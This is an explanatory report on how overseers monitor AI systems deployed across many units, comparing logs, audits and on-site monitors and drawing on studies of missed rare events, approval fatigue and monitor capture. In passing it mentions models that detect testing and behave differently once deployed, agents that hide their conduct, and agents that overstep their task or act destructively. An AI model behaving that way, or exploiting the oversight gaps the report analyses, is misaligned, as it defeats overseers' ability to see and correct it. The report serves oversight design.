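# Monitoring AI systems deployed across many units: people on site, logs and audits

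## What has to be watched when an AI system runs in many places?

Monitoring a deployed AI system means observing or measuring it after people start using it for real work. The system consists of a trained model and the software around it, such as the interface, the tools the model can call and the filters on its inputs and outputs. The same system may run at once in every branch of a bank, many commands of an army or thousands of a software company's customer accounts. A *unit* is a site, team, agency or account that uses the system under its own local management. The *overseer* is whoever wants to know what the system does across all the units, such as the model's developer, a head office, a regulator or a representative of the public.

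Tests before release give an overseer only part of the information they need. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give three reasons in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST. Controlled tests leave out most of the variety of real use, and a model may respond differently to the same input each time. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently once deployed.

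Monitoring is also harder across many units because the same model does different work in each. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, contrast teachers who draft lesson plans with software developers, and warn that measures taken across all tasks need careful handling when some tasks are prone to trouble. An overseer who looks only at the average over several hundred offices can easily miss one where things go badly wrong.

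### How one model reaches many units

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes three roles: the developer trains the model, the host runs it on servers, and the application provider builds the product people use. One company can fill all three roles, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT. What each party can see depends mainly on who hosts the model, because every request and answer passes through the host's machines.

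A developer that hosts its own model can keep a copy of the traffic. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for all use of its API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests. These logs may contain prompts and responses, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days. Some customers qualify for *zero data retention*, under which the provider keeps neither inputs nor outputs after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's staff then have no content to review, though safety software can still check each interaction as it happens.

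The deploying organisation, the customer whose units use the system, does not automatically see more than this. OpenAI's audit logs for API customers record administrative events, such as changes to users, projects and access keys, but not requests or responses. A head office can use them to see who added a user at one branch, but it needs a separate record to see what the branch asked.

When a third company hosts the model, the developer may be unable to see any of the traffic. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, sells access to other companies' models through its Bedrock service. It copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer has no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and answers, according to AWS's *Data protection*. Whether AWS keeps anything depends on the model. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps nothing for Anthropic's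 Claude Opus 4.8, whatever the customer's settings. For the more capable Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, it keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and AWS may have people review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. If a company's units use both kinds of model on Bedrock, AWS will therefore hold up to 30 days of records for some of their work and none for the rest.

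Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a general rule that records from the company's most capable models are kept for at least 30 days on every platform, with automated review. Many customers in regulated industries found that hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative, due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026. The records can stay in the customer's own cloud account, where Anthropic's software scans them and sends any flags straight to the customer. Until it is ready, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero data retention. OpenAI has been testing a different design with early customers, which looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).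 Both designs keep the content away from the developer's staff, but they differ in who is alerted first to a possible problem.

Many units have no dealings with a model's developer because the model is built into another company's product. The language-learning application Duolingo Max, for example, gave its users access to OpenAI's GPT-4. Both the application provider and the host receive the usage data, though Stein and colleagues note that users and application providers often expect the host to respect their privacy. The developer may not know what people do with its model unless the application provider finds out and tells it. Buyers reported a similar problem at NIST's workshops, where participants said they could not see what outside applications did with their data.

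An organisation can also run a model on its own servers or devices if the developer has published the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) or has agreed to install it there. A cloud company still hosts models that run on rented servers, but models on private hardware have many small hosts, and nobody can easily collect usage data at scale. Some of this hardware is on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. Much classified military work requires such networks.

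| Where the model runs | Developer sees | Deploying organisation sees | Unit sees | Outside overseer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own cloud | Prompts and answers for a limited time; no stored content under zero data retention | Account changes; content if it keeps its own record | Its own requests and what came of them | What the developer or customer discloses |
| Another company's cloud | On Amazon Bedrock, no prompts or answers; AWS keeps them for some models | Its account and settings; content if it keeps its own record | Its own requests and what came of them | What the host, developer or customer discloses |
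| Another company's product | The product's traffic, if the developer is also the host; perhaps little about the end user | What the product's vendor shows it | Its own requests, but little of what the vendor does with them | What the vendor discloses, and the results of testing the product from outside |
| The customer's own servers or devices | Nothing, unless the customer shares it | Whatever it chooses to record | Its own requests, and the record if it runs the machine | Very little, with no central host to ask |

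Observations from people in the unit deserve more attention than they usually get. A host's record ends with the system's answer or action, but people in the unit can see what happens next, such as whether a clerk checks a letter before it goes out. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides the work similarly, with developers tracking system stability and drift (gradual change in how the system performs) and organisations that adopt professional tools checking whether clinical work remains safe. It adds that data silos may limit monitoring across organisations. Official records also miss some use, because employees with an approved tool sometimes ask an AI service questions through a personal account.

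Outside overseers have the least information. The EU's AI Act relies largely on reporting before a product reaches the market, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, and the periodic updates that follow may not show a regulator how a system behaves in practice. Public incident databases rely mainly on media reports and public disclosures, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). Independent researchers can usually only send a system inputs and study its outputs.

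### What monitoring looks for

An overseer looks for malfunctions, such as the system giving wrong answers, failing to respond, or getting worse as the work changes. People may also misuse the system, for example to commit fraud or to run an attack through a company's account with stolen credentials. A unit may breach agreed limits without meaning harm, as when a team uses a tool approved for drafting letters to rank job applicants. An *agent*, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, may act beyond its task. Anthropic describes attempted misuse ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, which can include agents engaging in destructive behaviour on their own.

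These events leave different traces. A single wrong answer can reveal a fault. Only someone who knows the limits can spot a breach of them, and seeing that an agent has overstepped requires a record of its actions as well as its words. Sophisticated misuse can consist of many harmless-looking tasks spread across several sessions and accounts. Anthropic gives this as its reason for storing data for a period instead of checking each interaction and then discarding it.

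NIST's report sorts the field more finely, into six categories of monitoring after deployment. The examples here are illustrations.

| Category | What it measures | Example across units |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Summaries lose accuracy in offices with a new kind of file |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | The system fails at one site every Monday morning |
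| Human factors | How people and the system interact, and whether outputs are clear and good | Staff in one team approve answers without reading them |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | An outsider uses one branch's credentials |
| Compliance | Whether the system adheres to laws, standards and guidelines | A unit enters records that the law forbids it to share |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects downstream, including effects on human flourishing | Many employers reject the same applicants |

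NIST's staff derived the categories from three workshops in April and May 2025, with over 250 participants, and from a review of 87 papers. The categories are therefore a good guide to what practitioners worry about, but they are not evidence of how often each problem occurs. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, an agent that hides its conduct comes under security, but if it also breaks a privacy law, it would come under compliance too. Large-scale impacts are the hardest to fit into any unit's monitoring, because a harm spread over thousands of people may not be visible in any single case.

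### Two methods: presence, and logging with audit

*Presence-based oversight* relies on people on site, who may be there every day or only visit. An *embedded monitor* is a person whom the overseer places inside a unit to watch how people build or use an AI system and report to someone outside. A monitor from an independent organisation who works inside an AI developer, with access close to an employee's, is usually called an *embedded evaluator*. A *forward-deployed engineer* is an AI company's employee who builds and runs the system at a customer's site. Such an engineer may see much of what a monitor would see, but their job is to make the system work and may not include reporting on the customer.

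The other method begins with a *log*, an automatic record of what people asked the system, what it answered and what actions it took. Software at the host, in the application or in the unit can write the log. To find problems, a person or an *automated monitor* must then read it. An automated monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that flags what looks wrong. An *audit* is a structured check of records, systems or practices against a stated standard.

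Analysts can reach opposite verdicts from the same data when nobody has fixed the criterion beforehand. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica compared false alarm rates and found the tool unfair to Black defendants. The developer replied that its scores satisfied another definition of fairness, based on calibration (whether a given score means the same risk in each group).

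In practice the methods overlap, since auditors visit sites and embedded monitors read logs. The useful distinction is whether the first observation comes from a person who was there or from a machine-made record.

### Four steps from event to action

Monitoring of any kind stops a harmful event only if four things happen in turn. The event must be *within view*, meaning that a monitor is in a position to notice it or a log captures it. A person or program must *recognise* it as wrong and then *report* it. Finally, someone with the power to *act* must do so. The path from the report to that person is called *escalation*.

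Each step can fail in its own way. *Coverage*, the share of all relevant activity that a method could capture, gives the chance of the first step only if bad conduct is as likely to be in view as ordinary work. A log with excellent coverage still misses misuse that people move to a personal account. Bad conduct is harder to recognise when nobody has written down what to look for, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Participants in NIST's workshops complained of a lack of incentives to report incidents, and one asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" If a model's weights have been published, there may be nobody who can, because the developer cannot take back the copies.

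The chance that an event passes all four steps is a product:

P(action) = P(in view) × P(recognised, if in view) × P(reported, if recognised) × P(acted on, if reported)

Each probability after the first is conditional on success so far, so the formula holds even when the steps influence one another. With invented values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.12, so monitoring leads to action on 12 events in 100, even though each step succeeds at least half the time. If the overseer logs everything, the first value rises to 1 and the result doubles to 0.24, provided nothing else changes. But if the reviewers then have so much material that the share they recognise falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the result is 0.12 again, and complete logging leads to action on no more events than before.

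The product can never exceed its smallest factor. Repetition makes some failures easier to catch, because a reviewer who reads records at random gets a new chance each day to find a breach that recurs daily. It does not help in a unit that nobody visits and whose activity nobody records.

### An invented example: 300 units

The figures in this example are invented. An organisation runs the same AI system in 300 units. Each unit has 2,000 interactions with the system per day, for a total of 600,000 across all units. An interaction is one request, the system's answer and any action it took. Only three units break the rules, each in 20 interactions a day, and the overseer does not know which three. The overseer has ten reviewers, who can each read 200 interactions a day.

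Real units differ far more in size than these do. A reviewer who can read 200 short exchanges in a day can read far fewer records of an agent that worked for hours.

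## What can a person inside a unit see, and how much can one person cover?

An embedded monitor may visit a unit for an afternoon or have a desk there for years. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) treats the timing and length of such stays as separate choices. A review can happen when the host chooses, on a schedule, after an incident, or when the evaluator arrives unannounced. It can last a fixed time, as long as the questions require, or indefinitely. US regulators have used most of these arrangements in other industries for decades, and their staffing rules show roughly how many people each one needs.

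### Visits, residents and continuous inspection

Bank examination in the United States is an example of the *announced visit*. Federal law requires a full on-site examination of most banks every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. Before a visit, examiners usually send the bank a list of the records they want. The bank then has the files and the right staff ready, but it has also had time to clean up problems before the examiners see them.

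A *spot check* takes that time away. US law makes it a crime to give unauthorised advance notice of a workplace safety inspection. But the power to make spot checks can go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states call for a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No state has yet called for one (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*).

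*Resident inspectors* work at a site full time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed them at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and has normally assigned at least two to each site. NRC rules require the plant's owner to give inspectors office space and the same access as regular employees. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. A resident can therefore make a spot check on any working day. Two people can't watch a whole plant that runs around the clock, so they follow a programme of sample checks, such as inspecting one safety system or observing one maintenance job.

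The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has also long kept teams of resident examiners working all year at the largest US banks. The law sets how often the agency must examine a bank but not how many examiners it must send, so the agency bases the number on the bank's size, complexity and risk.

Slaughterhouses come closest to *continuous presence*, where an inspector looks at every item. Government inspectors must examine livestock before slaughter and every carcass afterwards, and a plant may not slaughter without them. The number of inspectors depends on the speed of the line. One older system for poultry allowed 35 birds a minute for each inspector. A 2014 rule let a single inspector watch up to 140 birds a minute once the company's own workers had sorted them. That leaves about 0.43 seconds per bird, enough to look at every bird but not to examine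 it closely.

The invented organisation has ten monitors for its 300 units. It would need 600 to match the nuclear plants' two residents per site, and 3,000 to read all of its 600,000 daily interactions if each person read 200 a day.

### What a person on site learns

On-site evaluators can talk to the people who run a safety system, sit in on meetings and compare what managers say with what they see. Charnock and colleagues add that employees may say more in informal conversation than through formal channels, and may mention concerns they have not raised with management. They list this among the risks to a developer's trade secrets, but it is also one of the main reasons for an overseer to send a person.

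The same applies in an office that merely uses AI. Suppose a log shows that someone asked for a list of employees over 60. The request would read the same whether they were planning a pension briefing or redundancies, but a colleague at the next desk probably knows which. A written policy may require two people to check every letter when in practice the second signs without opening it. Heavy use can look like satisfaction in a log even if half the staff distrust the answers and redo the work by hand. If a team leader started a bad practice with a spoken instruction, there may be no document to find.

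Activity records can mislead, because careful reading may look like idleness in a keyboard log. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a hidden fault. People spent about 62% of the task without typing when they caught the fault, compared with 43% when they missed it.

A bystander would not necessarily do better, because neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measures reliably separated good checking from bad. Asking people how thoroughly they had checked helped more. Their confidence in the result was high whether or not they had caught the fault, but people who caught one fault and missed another tended to report checking more thoroughly on the task where they caught it. Using this difference requires knowing a person's usual answer, which a resident might know but an occasional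 visitor would not.

Much of the case for having people on site rests on reasoning like this and on long practice in other industries. The two engagements at AI companies that Charnock and colleagues cite were short and covered a narrow range of activity.

### Ten monitors among 300 units

All of this assumes that the monitor is in the right unit. Suppose the ten reviewers in the 300-unit example become embedded monitors, one to a unit, in units chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them lands in one of the three offending units is:

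1 − (290 × 289 × 288) / (300 × 299 × 298) ≈ 0.097

The fraction is the chance that all three offending units are among the 290 with no monitor. So about nine times in ten, no monitor is in an offending unit, and the monitors' skill makes no difference. Staying longer doesn't help, because a monitor who spends a second year in a law-abiding unit learns nothing about the offenders and would have to move to another unit to find them. Hiring more monitors helps slowly. The overseer would need 62 for an even chance of having a monitor in at least one offending unit, and 189 for a 95% chance.

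A monitor who is in an offending unit and reads 200 of its 2,000 daily interactions at random will see an average of two of the 20 violations each day, and has about an 88% chance of seeing at least one. Over two days, the chance is nearly 99%.

Random placement also works well for detecting widespread practices. If 100 of the 300 units broke the rules, ten monitors would have about a 98% chance of reaching at least one of those units. A small team on site is therefore a reasonable way to learn about common habits, though it would probably miss problems confined to a few units.

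### How often people miss what is in front of them

The 88% figure counts violations that happen in front of the monitor, but people are bad at noticing rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for a target. When the target was present in 1% of cases instead of 50%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. In the invented example, violations also make up 1% of the interactions in an offending unit.

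*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons of this kind from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to say nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Radiologists and security officers did not differ significantly from novices.

The size of the effect is less certain. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, possibly because striking results were more likely to be published. The effect was also larger when experimenters told people after every search whether they had been right, and monitors at work seldom get such prompt feedback. The studies tested visual search, which is a different task from reading a transcript.

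Boredom may largely explain why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people 1,420 searches each and asked them after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and only one helped people find more rare targets. That remedy was short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also produced more false alarms.

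Monitoring AI systems is also difficult because much of what monitors read looks finished and correct. People tend to accept what an automated system tells them, a habit known as *automation bias*. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten ratings were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that describes the experiment, warns against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that deference also tends to grow as an answer becomes harder to check independently, which is a problem for anyone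 reviewing several hours of an agent's work.

The coding experiment is closer to a monitor's job. Participants knew the automatic checks covered only basic functions, yet they missed 43 of 71 hidden faults. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Programming skill helped, but experience with AI agents did not.

A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The comparison involves few people and different tasks, so it is weak evidence about how quickly vigilance fades. The share of hidden faults caught rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants saw their first results.

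### Clicking "approve"

Developers of AI agents rely heavily on people to catch mistakes. In a study of 86 deployed agent systems by Pan and colleagues, reported in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. Many agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file.

Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggest that this protection weakens over time. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. When permission prompts did appear, users approved 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now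 the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A 97% approval rate proves little by itself, since most of the commands were probably harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were each shown one plainly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users would. Anthropic also published the result in support of a product change that replaced most of these prompts with an automated monitor. Even so, the failure rate among real users could be well below the measured 86% and still be high.

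In the user study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants under one design wrote rules for an agent in advance. Most of these rules told the agent to ask, and participants approved 133 of the 148 actions it carried out that went beyond its task. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that software practitioners may also approve actions out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving.

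The people in these studies were users with work to finish. An embedded monitor has no deadline that depends on the agent, so they should do better. The 300-unit example shows that the size of this difference matters a good deal. In the table, the monitor is already in an offending unit and reads 200 interactions a day. The catch rates come from very different tasks, so the table shows how sensitive the result is to attention and doesn't predict what a monitor would achieve.

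| Share of violations recognised on reading | Source of the share | Chance of catching at least one in a day | In five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Perfect attention | 88% | Over 99% |
| 70% | Wolfe's searches with targets in 1% of cases | 77% | Over 99% |
| 39% | Hidden faults in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues | 55% | 98% |
| 13.6% | Dangerous commands in the test by Anthropic | 24% | 75% |
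| 5% | The same test, after 50 or more prompts | 10% | 39% |

The reassuring figures in the last column depend on every miss being bad luck that may not recur the next day. A monitor who does not know that a practice is wrong, or has come to regard it as normal, will miss it on the fifth day for the same reason as on the first.

### Davis-Besse

Something like this happened at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio. In March 2002, during a shutdown for refuelling, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the reactor's pressure at that spot. The corrosion had gone on for several years while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had resident inspectors at the plant.

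Boric acid had collected on the lid, and rust-coloured particles kept clogging the filters of radiation monitors in the reactor building. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leakage and corrosion but had not recognised their importance or fully passed on what they knew. The NRC also considered the owner a good performer, so it carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions.

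Much of the evidence at Davis-Besse was within view, and the failures came at two of the four steps from event to action, recognition and reporting. A third resident with the same training and the same good opinion of the owner might well have walked past the same deposits. This is one case, though, and it is famous because it went wrong. A leak that a resident spots early rarely gets a congressional report, so the case can't be used to estimate how often residents fail.

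### Choosing where to look

Defenders of small teams reasonably answer the arithmetic by saying that monitors don't need to read everything if they choose well where to look. Anthropic similarly argues that users of agents need to be able to step in when it matters but don't need to approve every action. Its experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

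Those interruptions are only partial support, because many of them are ordinary steering that would happen even with a perfectly safe agent. In a sample that Anthropic's own model sorted by reason, people interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much in 17%.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users refuse only 3% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste. Still, people evidently engage less with repeated requests to run scripts than with one decision about a whole piece of work, and a monitor with limited time could concentrate on decisions of that kind.

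Choosing well helps even more when placing monitors. Suppose the overseer uses complaints, past breaches and sudden changes in use to list 30 suspect units, and all three offenders are on the list. Ten monitors placed at random within the list have about a 72% chance of reaching at least one offender, compared with 10% if placed at random among all units, without having to read any more interactions.

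The gain depends entirely on how many of the three offenders are on the list. If only one is, the chance is 33%, and if none are, it is zero, which is worse than placing monitors blindly. Davis-Besse shows this risk, because the NRC was also choosing where to look when it gave less attention to an owner it trusted. A unit with few complaints may be well run, or its staff may have stopped complaining.

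The overseer could hedge by sending seven monitors to the suspect units and three to units picked at random from the other 270. With only ten monitors, this gives up a lot of detection for very little protection against a wrong list. If the list is right, the chance of reaching an offender falls from 72% to 56%. If the list has missed all three offenders, the chance rises from zero to about 3%.

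## Whose side does an embedded monitor end up on?

A monitor who is in the right unit and recognises a breach may still have reasons not to report it. They share an office with the people they would report on, rely on those people for explanations and may hope to work for them one day. Monitors can drift towards serving the interests of the people they monitor, which is called *capture*. A monitor can also be so loyal to the overseer that the unit shuts them out or can't work properly around them.

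### What silence is worth

Economists usually analyse capture with a model that Jean Tirole published in 1986. A *principal* wants to know what an *agent* is doing but can't see it, so the principal hires a *supervisor* who can. Here the principal is the overseer, the agent is the unit and the supervisor is the embedded monitor. The monitor and the unit can secretly agree that the monitor will hide evidence in return for a favour from the unit.

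Tirole (1985) points out, in the working-paper version of *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, that without such bargains the principal could get honest reports by paying the supervisor a flat salary, because the supervisor would gain nothing by lying. But a flat salary doesn't penalise lying either, so even a small secret favour can persuade the supervisor to lie.

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, apply the model to a regulated firm and work out how large the reward for reporting must be. In simplified notation, the condition is:

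(1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ B

Here s₁ is the monitor's income if they report the evidence, s₀ is their income if they claim to have found nothing, and B is what the unit gains from silence. Favours are wasteful to a degree measured by λ, so the unit must spend 1 + λ dollars to give the monitor something they value at one dollar. The left side is therefore what the unit must spend to compensate the monitor for the reward they lose by keeping quiet. If that is at least B, the bargain isn't worth making for the unit.

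Suppose a unit saves $100,000 a year by letting an AI agent settle claims that the rules reserve for staff. The figures are invented.

| Situation | Unit's gain from silence | Cost to the unit of a favour worth $1 to the monitor | Reward needed for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit can pay cash safely | $100,000 | $1 | $100,000 |
| The unit can only offer favours, such as a future job | $100,000 | $4 | $25,000 |
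| Strict rules make favours harder to give | $100,000 | $10 | $10,000 |
| Favours cost $4, but the unit has less to hide | $50,000 | $4 | $12,500 |

The overseer can also make silence risky. Suppose an independent person checks the monitor's work 20% of the time and always finds what the monitor hid, and the monitor then pays a $50,000 penalty. Silence costs the monitor $10,000 on average, so the reward needed in the second row falls from $25,000 to $15,000. The model doesn't include this check, but researchers later tried a similar one in India.

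Laffont and Tirole find that the principal should respond partly by reducing what the firm has at stake. An overseer of AI systems could do this by treating honest mistakes mildly. If a unit loses its AI system after any breach, it has far more reason to want the monitor's silence than if it only has to fix the problem. But mild treatment also gives units less reason to avoid breaches.

In the model, a sensible principal sets the reward high enough to prevent secret favours. So an absence of bribery scandals doesn't show that capture is unimportant, since the organisation may be paying a good deal to prevent it. The model also assumes that a supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it. But a monitor who reports on something as vague as a team's attitude to safety could invent a finding, so a bonus for each finding might lead to false accusations.

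*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends the model to a supervisor who accepts a favour in return for not looking for evidence, so there may be none to hide. In an office, the favour could be as innocent as a manager giving the monitor interesting work that takes up most of the week.

### Ties that need no bribe

Tirole models favours as money to keep the mathematics simple, but expects most of them to take other forms because money leaves evidence. Workers can reward a helpful foreman by not striking or complaining. A defence contractor can hire an official it has dealt with and say it wanted the official's talent. Such understandings are usually unspoken, and are easier to maintain when the same two people deal with each other for years.

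The hope of a job can affect a monitor long before anyone makes an offer. Laffont and Tirole quote a warning by J. Ronald Fox, a former US assistant secretary of defense, that officers who were too strict with contractors might damage their chances of a second career. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows that a firm may prefer to promise regulators future jobs rather than bribe them. Bribes have to be secret, but a firm can hire lenient regulators openly, so those still in office can expect the same treatment.

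A monitor also depends on the host's staff to explain what an agent's output means, mention that a procedure has changed and invite the monitor to the meeting where the team discusses it. They could stop helping after one unwelcome report. The monitor might sensibly let a small breach pass to keep the access they would need to find a large one, and then make the same choice when the next small breach occurs.

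Other ties don't involve any calculation. A monitor who spends a year with a hospital team may come to like the staff and share their hope that the system will help patients. The monitor may then sincerely see a skipped check as a reasonable shortcut. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in a Paris accounting office and in France's tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their employees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission didn't need a favour to think well of the owner of Davis-Besse, and its good opinion led it to ask fewer questions.

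The remedy for capture depends on whether it is mainly a bargain with the unit or a change in the monitor's outlook. If it is a bargain, the overseer can offer the monitor more than the unit does. But a reward for reporting problems will do little if the monitor honestly no longer sees a problem, and the overseer then needs a different person or a second opinion.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

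A field experiment in Gujarat, India, provides the best evidence on this question. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the plant chooses and pays. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures the pollution. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the work would usually cost, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

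Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants. They randomly assigned half the plants in each of two regions to a new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
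- An independent agency made unannounced *back-checks*, in which it repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- From the start of the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract less attention than a suspiciously clean result. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report, which implies a rate of about 6%. The plants' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. These plants risked the most from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

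Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest people with honest ones. In Gujarat, at least, better incentives were enough to change what auditors reported, though Duflo and colleagues mention earlier work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client.

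An auditor who visits three times a year, however, has far less chance to become deeply involved with the people on site than a resident monitor does. The trial is therefore good evidence about bargains between monitors and the people they monitor, but weak evidence about friendship between them. The auditors were also measuring something that a second person could measure again. Because the researchers introduced all four changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed, although other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy had some effect of its own.

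### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers do much of the checking that new designs meet its rules. At Boeing, employees known as authorised representatives act on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing pays their salaries and manages their careers. The practical advantage is that Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than outsiders do. In terms of Tirole's model, though, the FAA gives representatives little or no reward for reporting a problem, while Boeing can easily penalise them for it.

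Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The US House transportation committee investigated for 18 months and, according to AirInsight, found several cases in which authorised representatives failed to give the FAA important information that could have made the aircraft safer. In some of these cases, a representative had raised the concern inside Boeing.

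Boeing had evidence before the crashes that some of its representatives felt undue pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey included in the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt such pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. These self-reports don't show how often pressure changed a decision. Claims Journal (2020) reports that the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure on members of the unit.

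The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Those experts were government employees who had recognised a problem and reported it. Even an independent monitor achieves little if the people who receive the reports are closer to the company than the monitor is.

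The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) notes that staff of the committee's majority party prepared the report. The investigation also began with two disasters, so it can't show how well delegation works in ordinary years. It is still good evidence of how information can stop inside a company when the monitor works for the company it monitors.

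### Bank examiners

Examiners at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York don't work for the banks they supervise, which avoids the most obvious problem at Boeing. In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what had gone wrong there before the 2008 financial crisis. Beim, who had unrestricted access, described a culture of groupthink in which managers sought consensus and several layers of vetting watered down findings, according to Common Dreams (2014). Examiners were afraid to make a mistake or contradict their superiors, and some gatekeepers used their authority to protect the banks.

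CU Times (2014) reports that one supervisor told Beim's team of seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job. But some of the people Beim interviewed attributed the deference to a lack of seniority, training, experience and confidence among the staff who dealt with each bank. A junior examiner who faces a senior banker may give way simply because the banker knows more.

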